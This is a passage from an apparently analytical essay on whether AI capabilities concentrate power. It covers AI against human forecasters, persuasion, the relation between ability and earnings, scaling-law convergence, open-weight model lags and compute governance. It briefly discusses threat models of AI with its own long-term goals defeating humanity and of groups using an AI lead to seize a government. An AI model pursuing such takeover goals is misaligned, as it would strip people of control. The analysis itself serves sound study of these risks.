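But that small improvement can be worth a lot in a positional contest. If a betting market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 when the candidate wins, the perfect forecaster expects to get back 70 cents, a profit of 17 per cent. The irreducible error also depends on what people know. If a private poll moves the candidate's chance from 70 to 90 per cent, that error falls from 0.21 to 0.09, and whoever has the poll can predict better than an equally clever rival without it.

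Weather forecasting shows why more computing power often extends predictions only slightly. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast stops being useful once its temperature error reaches 6.4 degrees. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees has 12 useful days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and making it ten times smaller adds fewer than seven. In practice, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. They also cite an estimate that weather prediction is worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, so even small improvements can be valuable.

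In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that humans already perform some important tasks with close to the lowest possible error. They think computers beat people so decisively at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and few real tasks do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

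### AI against expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score |
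|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the latest one would appear by chance more than 90% of the time. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in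 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that those people had worked largely alone and rarely made more than small updates to their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. It also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, since the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, AI did no better than the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it on such decisions, according to Good Judgment.

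In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the suspicion that AI forecasters copy market prices. None of the 527 ForecastBench entries reliably beat the market price given with the question. The superforecasters' median prediction did not either, so on these questions a system that copied the price would look like an expert. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the Metaculus results, where the AI systems went from far behind the professionals to roughly level in a year.

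Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than people, so parity is consistent with their prediction. AI scores should now level off if forecasting has a ceiling near the human level, and should soon pass human scores if it does not. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is happening. We also cannot learn how far both AI and people are from the irreducible error by comparing them with each other.

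By November, Alexander considered AI at least as good as the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and he named conditional forecasts as one of the remaining challenges (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). Whether a party will win the next election is a traditional question, while how its victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash is a conditional one. Leaders need conditional forecasts most because they have to compare the consequences of possible decisions.

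### Persuading voters

Experiments on AI persuasion often test only low-stakes responses. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which some participants reported whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI system. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being manipulated. Neither test shows whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous or make a large sacrifice. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already failing or soon will.

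However, a politician rarely needs to persuade people to make large sacrifices, since voters sacrifice nothing by changing their vote. In an election with ten million voters, a party that trails by 49.8 to 50.2 per cent can win by persuading slightly more than one voter in 500 to switch. Even if humans are close to the limit of persuasion in a single conversation, no campaign has enough skilled people to talk to every voter at length. AI could do this without being more persuasive than a good canvasser, which would give a campaign an advantage unless the other side used it too.

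### Barak and Edelman on leaders

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior information processing helps most over short and medium horizons. Far enough ahead, they say, chaos and other people's reactions make an elaborate plan no more reliable than a simple rule. They therefore expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company may have to wait ten years to learn whether its ten-year strategy was right.

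They support this with test scores that Dal Bó and colleagues collected from Swedish men's military entrance examinations. If information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread; about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.)

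| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

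Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies and earn a third as much. But in the same data, heads of larger companies score higher than heads of smaller ones, and members of parliament score slightly higher than mayors, so people with more power tend to have higher scores within both business and politics. Doctors may score higher partly because medical schools select students by academic results, while company boards also look for experience and skill at managing people.

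A low average intelligence among leaders would not show that extra intelligence is useless to them. Suppose that success has a correlation of 0.3 with ability and otherwise depends on luck, character and connections. If all of these follow a bell curve, people three standard deviations above the mean in success will average only 0.9 standard deviations above it in ability. That is very close to the figure for the heads of large companies, yet in this example every additional unit of ability helps as much as the last. Boards would still be right to prefer the cleverer of two otherwise identical candidates, though they seldom have such a choice.

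Barak and Edelman mainly argued that AI with long-term goals of its own would not defeat humanity, because its human opponents would also have AI engineers and advisers. Chess makes this argument somewhat less reassuring. They note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero and the stronger engines that followed, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything.

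Their argument is less reassuring about a person or company with better AI than everyone else. They expect AI to become very good at hacking, software and technology. A company that controlled the best AI for those tasks could gain power even if a fairly ordinary human chose its strategy.

### Ability and top earnings

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the earnings of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on ability tests they had taken as conscripts. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but above €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably mattered a great deal.

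Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish data and found no plateau. Instead, average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. The top 1 per cent of earners scored at the 80th percentile on average, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored only 8 percentiles lower than those at the 90th. The very highest wages in the Finnish data were replaced with a lower figure, which should, if anything, have hidden this pattern.

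*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) then compared Finland with Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners in both countries, and scores again rose most steeply among the highest earners. Very low scores were almost absent among top earners, though some men with high scores earned very little.

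Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the countries may classify business owners' income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden put less effort into the test. The Finnish and Norwegian results make a general plateau unlikely, but all three countries tested only men, and high earnings are at best a rough indication of power.

Selection could also produce the Swedish result without any fall in the value of ability. Suppose that one man in 200, chosen at random, inherits a highly paid position in a family firm. These men would fill half of the top 1 per cent of earners and have average scores, so they would lower the group's average even if ability were still worth just as much to everybody else.

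To find out what ability is worth, we have to ask instead how earnings change as scores rise. Terviö found that average earnings in Finland rise at every level of ability, and fastest near the top. For Sweden, the review *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes a study by Lindqvist and colleagues in which earnings rose most steeply among men with the lowest scores and at a similar rate for all the others. So higher scores seem to have kept bringing higher earnings even in Sweden, the country with the plateau.

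These studies provide little evidence about minds far outside the human range. The military tests sort people into nine groups, and the top group begins about 1.75 standard deviations above average, so it includes both people who are one in 25 and people who are one in a million. A researcher who had studied only human chess players would have had no data above Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, and could not have predicted from the players' results that Stockfish would exceed it by 665 points.

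### Small advantages, many copies and research

Small advantages can accumulate even when each one makes little difference by itself. Suppose that two companies compete for a series of independent, equally valuable contracts, and the better one has a 51 per cent chance of winning each. It has a 73 per cent chance of winning more than half of 1,000 contracts, and a 98 per cent chance of winning more than half of 10,000. If it reinvests what it wins and grows 1 per cent a month faster than its rival, its size relative to that rival will increase 3.3-fold over ten years.

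A small advantage in ability adds up in purchasing, pricing or trading, where a company makes thousands of separate decisions. It helps less with a decision to start a war, which a leader makes only once, so luck cannot average out. But high-speed trading firms collected millions of tiny gains without becoming powerful, because they could not use those gains to widen their lead.

AI can also be faster and more numerous than people without being smarter. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, because further gains eventually become marginal. But he adds that machines have other advantages, including greater processing speed. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. An organisation that could get equally good forecasts cheaply and immediately would use them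 for decisions that did not justify the expense before.

Adding more forecasters does not always improve forecasts. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. Cheap forecasting may not give anyone a lasting lead, because several competing companies have reached about the same level on ForecastBench, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

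Research may reward greater ability more than prediction does. A mathematician doesn't have to guess what other people will do, and a proof has no irreducible error. Terviö cites Finnish research by Aghion and colleagues, which found that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on one part of the military test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams discusses a large study of people who were in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability at age 13. Even within this group, the study gives no support to the idea that achievement stops rising with ability.

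Mathematics in 2026 provided much better evidence that returns continue beyond the human level. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which AI helped to produce, also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. A separate proof of the general version, made without AI, was announced the same day, so the problem was not beyond human ability. But generations of the world's best mathematicians had failed to solve it, and the extra ability that AI added was clearly still worth having.

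AI teams also produced computer-checked versions of enormous proofs within weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI can far surpass people in only a few intellectual tasks, at least if it extends to mathematics. They also weaken the distinction between short-range engineering and long-range planning. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that science needs long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, but nobody could be sure of its value until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

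A published proof gives its discoverer prestige but little power, since everyone can use it. But an advantage in research can bring power through secret discoveries, such as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography, even if nobody can predict elections or stock markets much better than before.

### What else intelligence needs

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a more general approach, which is to ask about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a task would benefit from more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. He compares this to an air force, which needs planes as well as pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves nothing once every plane has one.

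Amodei lists five things that can limit those returns. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on living cells may take days however clever the researcher is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, through laws, habits and institutions. Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on how fast a signal can travel.

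Most of these limits can loosen with time. Researchers might develop a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or build a larger particle accelerator to get the missing data. In biology, Amodei thinks that more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that even the remaining bottlenecks would hold, given far more intellectual work than humanity has ever devoted to any subject. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project goes further and expects self-improving AI to make today's estimates of its limits irrelevant.

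If intelligence becomes plentiful, the people who own the resources it is used with may gain the most. In the air force example, cheap pilots make planes more valuable. Cheap AI researchers would make laboratories, factories, computer chips and private data more valuable. Diminishing returns to intelligence could therefore shift power to the owners of these resources without spreading it more widely.

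The limits also apply unequally. Amodei assumes that well-designed AI would avoid breaking laws or harming people, which is one reason its work would take time. A ruler who ignores the law, or a company that can persuade a government to change it, would face fewer limits than a hospital testing a cancer drug.

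## AI models: whether cheaper models catch up

If abundant intelligence enriches whoever owns the laboratories, chips and data, it matters who can afford that intelligence. Training a leading AI model cost about $500 million in early 2026, which very few organisations can pay. But Gundlach and colleagues expect developers with much less money to catch up, because each extra dollar spent on computing power improves a model less than the last.

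### What the scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how these predictions are usually scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 20 per cent gives a score of 1.61, 50 per cent gives 0.69, and 100 per cent gives zero. The model's *loss*, or log-perplexity, is its average score over a long text, and lower is better.

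No model can get the loss down to zero, because people who really like something do not always mean chocolate. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls towards its minimum as developers use more compute:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here *C* is the compute used in training, *L0* is the unavoidable part of the loss, and *A* and α come from experiments. Gundlach and colleagues use 1,070 for *A*, 0.155 for α and 1.7 for *L0*. The term A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Ten times as much compute removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

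### A fixed budget against a growing one

Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model. That buys about 10^20 calculations and leaves a reducible loss of 0.85. One developer spends $1,000 on a new model every year. The other, the frontier developer, multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, roughly as the largest companies did between 2010 and 2022.

Both developers benefit from progress they don't have to pay for. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many calculations, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. *Effective compute*, which counts both improvements, therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer. It grows 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14-fold a year for the frontier developer, whose spending also grows 3.57-fold a year.

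Raising these growth rates to the power −0.155 gives the yearly change in reducible loss. The fixed-budget developer keeps 81 per cent of its reducible loss each year, and the frontier developer keeps 66 per cent. The unavoidable loss is the same for both and cancels out, so after *t* years the gap between them is

0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

The gap starts at zero, because the developers start level. It ends at zero too, because both terms vanish in the long run. In between it has a single peak, when the two losses are falling equally fast. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date of the peak:

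t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

where *g_h*, *g_a* and *g_i* are the growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With the numbers above, this is ln(2.64/1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27), or about 3.3 years.

| Years | Frontier developer's budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
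| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

In the tenth year, the frontier developer outspends its rival 336,000 to one, but its advantage has slowly fallen to less than half its peak. The $113 trillion in the last row is impossible, since it is about what the whole world produces in a year. Spending that started at $500 million in 2026 and grew at this rate would pass $100 trillion in less than ten years, so investment growth has to slow well before then, which would help the followers. Gundlach and colleagues find that halting this growth after five years makes surprisingly little difference to the gap, because by then the frontier developer gains so little from spending more.

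The gap between a model trained on a fixed budget and the best model in the world peaks about 3.3 years after that budget was enough to train the best one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was enough in 2017, so the gap for that budget peaked long ago. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI spent on GPT-2 in 2019, the gap peaked in the early to mid-2020s. A company that could match the leaders in 2026 and then froze its budget at $500 million would fall further behind until about 2029. These dates depend heavily on α. An older estimate of 0.057, which implies that returns diminish less steeply, moves the peak from 3.3 years to about nine.

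### Benchmarks, prices and an inconclusive test

People buy a model for its abilities rather than its loss. To connect the two, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from international law to religion. On this curve, the cheap and expensive models start with similar scores, move far apart and then converge. Some of the convergence occurs because the curve levels off at 80 per cent, as no model in their data scored higher.

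The expensive model keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. If one model gets 80 per cent of questions right and another gets 60 per cent, the first will get five in a row right 33 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the judge needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That is 13 tokens when the gap in the table above is at its peak, 30 after ten years and about 220 after twenty. They present this rise as further evidence of convergence, and it is, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, so an ideal judge could still tell the two models apart after twenty years.

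Real prices fit the theory well. In the testing firm Artificial Analysis's records of commercial models, the gap between the best model overall and the best one costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly on a harder version of the same exam. The price of running a model of given ability was falling at least ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon paid for a much larger model. Buyers catch up much faster than developers because training a model ten times as large normally takes about 100 times as much compute, since it also needs ten times as much data.

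The evidence about developers themselves was inconclusive. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) instead. The gap between the best models with seven billion parameters and the best models of any size appeared to be constant or growing. It was largest in 2023 and 2024, but under their theory it should peak around 2027. This result doesn't support the theory, but it is only weak evidence against it, because they had few data points and a small model may have been trained with an unusually large amount of compute.

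Being able to buy a good model cheaply is much less reassuring about the concentration of power than being able to train one, because the seller can raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the service off. Users of a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run, do not depend on a seller in this way.

### Meek and mighty metrics

In the table of losses, the difference between the two models' losses starts shrinking after 3.3 years, but the ratio of their reducible losses keeps growing. The frontier model's reducible loss is half the other model's at 3.3 years, a seventh after ten years and a fiftieth after twenty. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, works out when the choice between these two measures matters.

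Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance on some measure when its developer uses effective compute *C*. More compute never makes *P* worse, since a developer can always keep its earlier model. The measure is *meek* if, for any two growth rates *b* > *a* > 1 and any starting point *C0*,

P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

In words, a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster gets no lasting advantage. If the gap persists or grows, the measure is *mighty*.

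Every measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows indefinitely, so both scores rise towards the same limit and the gap between them eventually shrinks towards zero. This includes every exam marked out of 100.

For measures without a bound, the dividing line between meek and mighty is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Log *C* is mighty, because it grows by a fixed amount each year for each developer, and by more for the frontier developer. Taking the logarithm again turns that widening gap into one that settles at a constant, which is ln(2.64/1.37), or 0.66, if compute grows 14-fold a year for the frontier developer and 3.92-fold for the other. An unbounded measure whose growth is reasonably regular is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. Going from 10^20 calculations to 10^40 raises ln ln *C* by just 0.69, so in practice almost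 any useful measure that can grow forever will be mighty.

Of two closely related measures, one can have an upper limit while the other has none. Suppose that a task consists of *n* independent steps, all of which have to succeed, and that a model fails each step with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which cannot exceed 1. The longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. In the table below, both developers' models start by failing one step in ten, and their error rates then fall in proportion to the reducible losses calculated above.

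| Years | Success on a 20-step task: fixed budget | Success on a 20-step task: frontier | Steps completed half the time: fixed budget | Steps completed half the time: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 49% | 77% | 20 | 53 |
| 10 | 79% | 97% | 57 | 414 |
| 20 | 97% | 99.9% | 478 | 25,000 |

The two models are the same throughout. A customer who only needs 20-step tasks would hardly notice the difference in the last row, but one who needs 10,000-step tasks could use only the frontier model.

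A standard measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success. They found that the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the frontier's horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Based on that trend, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that a developer with a fixed budget would progress at about 55 per cent of the frontier's speed. If the developer started level with the frontier, after ten years it would be 4.5 years behind, and its time horizon would be about 200 times shorter. But its chance of success on one-hour tasks would approach the frontier's.

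A chess engine on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so running one on a supercomputer gives no further advantage against human players. The extra computing power may still help against other engines.

So the right measure depends on what the user values. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a software engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. That engineer will care less and less about having the best model, while a second engineer, who wants to hand over the longest possible project, will always prefer it. Neither measure captures payoffs that depend on beating rivals, so a shrinking gap does not protect a follower that has to win outright. A growing gap brings power only if somebody has a use for the extra performance, and an owner whose projects all end after fifty steps gains little from a model that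 can complete 25,000.

### How much progress is shared

The fixed-budget developer catches up in this theory because it gets every improvement in algorithms free. But leading companies have reasons to keep their best methods secret. At the extreme, if they kept all of them secret, followers would benefit only from cheaper hardware. The gap in loss would then peak after 5.8 years instead of 3.3, would be 2.7 times as large at its peak, and would take almost 22 years to fall to half its peak. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* is right that followers still converge on meek measures as long as shared progress does not stop entirely, but convergence is of little use to followers if it takes two decades.

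Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much a developer could gain from public knowledge alone. They trained small models using published methods and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, public progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is a large gain, but well below the 2.8-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Small experiments may miss some of the gains. The result also suggests that a company could protect its lead by keeping its data private, even if its methods leaked.

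Some methods mainly help developers who already have a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Publishing it would widen the gap in effective compute between a small developer and a large one, training at those two scales, by a factor of 3.6. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* treats this as faster growth for the frontier developer, which delays convergence on meek measures but does not prevent it.

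Followers have done better than these doubts suggest. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and estimates the training compute of some models. V4-Pro, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026, scores 149.7 on the index, almost the same as the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, and used about a seventh of the training compute. Algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold a year should only have halved the compute needed over those eight and a half months. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio may be quite different, but the comparison gives no sign that secrecy was holding DeepSeek back.

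Methods also take time to spread among the leading companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If the cause was the same, as nostalgebraist suspects, Anthropic, one of the richest AI companies, needed about a year to get the full benefit of a widely known technique.

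### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI's index also gives a rough measure of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The table pairs each open model with the first closed model in the data that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
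| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 |

All four are Chinese, and all the closed models are American. The lag has no clear trend over these seven months. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lag in any single row could easily be wrong by a few months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, that the lag averaged about three months. Developers may also train their models on material that resembles published tests, which would make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are in ordinary use.

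A lag of about half a year is much shorter than the theory implies for a developer with a fixed budget. But DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors are well funded and their budgets have presumably grown, so the table is better evidence about rich followers than about poor ones. These companies also give their models away, so a developer that could never afford to train GLM-5.2 can still download it. How fast everyone else catches up then depends on whether a few companies keep releasing their models, and whether their government keeps letting them.

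No company has stayed ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But the lead has passed among a small group of companies, as it does in high-speed trading.

Even if everyone had equally good models, an owner with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies, which is a large advantage on any job that is easy to split up. Ownership of computing capacity is very uneven. Three companies supply most cloud computing, and the United States probably has most of the world's AI capacity. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* leaves open how far an owner could pull ahead by doing more tasks rather than doing each one better. Falling prices do not remove this advantage. If the cost of a task falls to a ninth, a rich company and a poor one can both do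 nine times as many tasks, and the ratio between them stays the same.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders had to estimate the losses of leading companies' models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which was not in their training data. Pachocki argued that loss could serve as a shared measure for safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures would also help competitors judge OpenAI's position.

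*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and at an annual rate of about 17 per cent after it.

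If a developer's effective compute grows at a steady rate, its loss should instead fall by less each year, as it does in the calculation for the fixed and growing budgets. The bend does not refute the scaling law, because the law relates loss to compute, not to time. Effective compute may have started growing much faster. By the formula, a sevenfold acceleration from about the same loss could mean, for example, that effective compute went from growing 1.5-fold a year to growing 17-fold a year.

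The bend may have a one-off cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as combining two years of research. The bend may therefore reflect an unusually slow period followed by the release of a backlog, in which case the later rate will not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the early part of the record similarly, because the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but still expects progress to keep accelerating. The measurement is also in some doubt. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact.

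On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's main models gained 0.9 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, and 1.1 points a month from then until GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is nothing like a sevenfold acceleration. Loss had also failed to track capability in earlier models. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss record in reply, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage at all.

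This is a serious limit on the theory of meek models, which is about loss. Gundlach and colleagues say models converge because they all approach the same target, human text, and can learn only so many abilities from it. A model trained on its own attempts has no such fixed target. They say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds for this kind of training. OpenAI's record also shows that a company can barely improve on this measure for three years and then improve quickly, so a follower that has almost caught up may not stay close.

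### Models that nobody else can use

The table of open models measures each lag from the date the public could first use the closed model, so it leaves out any time the company used that model privately. OpenAI's record includes an internal model with a lower loss than any it had released. If a company uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it seven months after release, the table shows a lag of seven months, but the company had its model eleven months before the open one matched it.

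Followers can learn a good deal from a released model by testing it, studying its answers or training another model on them, but they can learn very little from a model they cannot use. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, so such models have already given their owners knowledge that others lacked. If companies permanently kept their best systems for internal use, the published lag could fall to zero while the real lag grew, because public scores would compare followers only with the models that leaders chose to sell.

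### What catching up would spread

If the cost of a given level of performance falls 3.92-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, matching a model that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost about $8 million in 2029 and about $540,000 in 2031. At that rate, universities, modest-sized companies and criminal groups could train such a model themselves within five years. If later developers benefited only from cheaper hardware, they would still need $93 million in 2031.

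Many abilities become dangerous once a model passes a threshold, even if better models exist. For example, if cheaper models caught up enough to reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon, many people would have access to that ability. The richest developers could keep their advantage in other dangerous uses, where the harm depends on having more capability than the defender or on attacking more targets faster. Every additional developer adds risk if one badly behaved system can cause a catastrophe, but wide access helps defenders if they can pool the work of many well-behaved systems.

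Convergence also weakens rules that depend on compute. American and European rules have set thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 training calculations, respectively, above which models get the closest scrutiny. With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, a model trained just below the European threshold in a little over two years could match one trained at the American threshold today. Export controls on chips would likewise only delay a rival on measures where cheaper models catch up, though they could keep it behind indefinitely on measures where cheaper models don't. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments may also have to regulate data and algorithms, which are much easier to copy and hide than a data center.

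Convergence would also reduce the reward for staying ahead. If customers value only performance that cheaper models can match, a company that outspends its rivals gains only a temporary advantage, and investors may eventually refuse to fund the next one. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, revenue has so far grown quickly enough to justify the spending.

Gundlach and colleagues call the years of greatest inequality a "governance window", when a government has only a few developers to supervise and those developers can learn to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. They add that a small group could use the same years to accumulate power. GLM-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by only seven months, but that would cover most of an election campaign, and the Soviet coup of 1991 was over in three days. A group that used its lead to take control of a government could keep that control after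 a free model caught up.

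## AI research done by AI: whether a lead keeps growing

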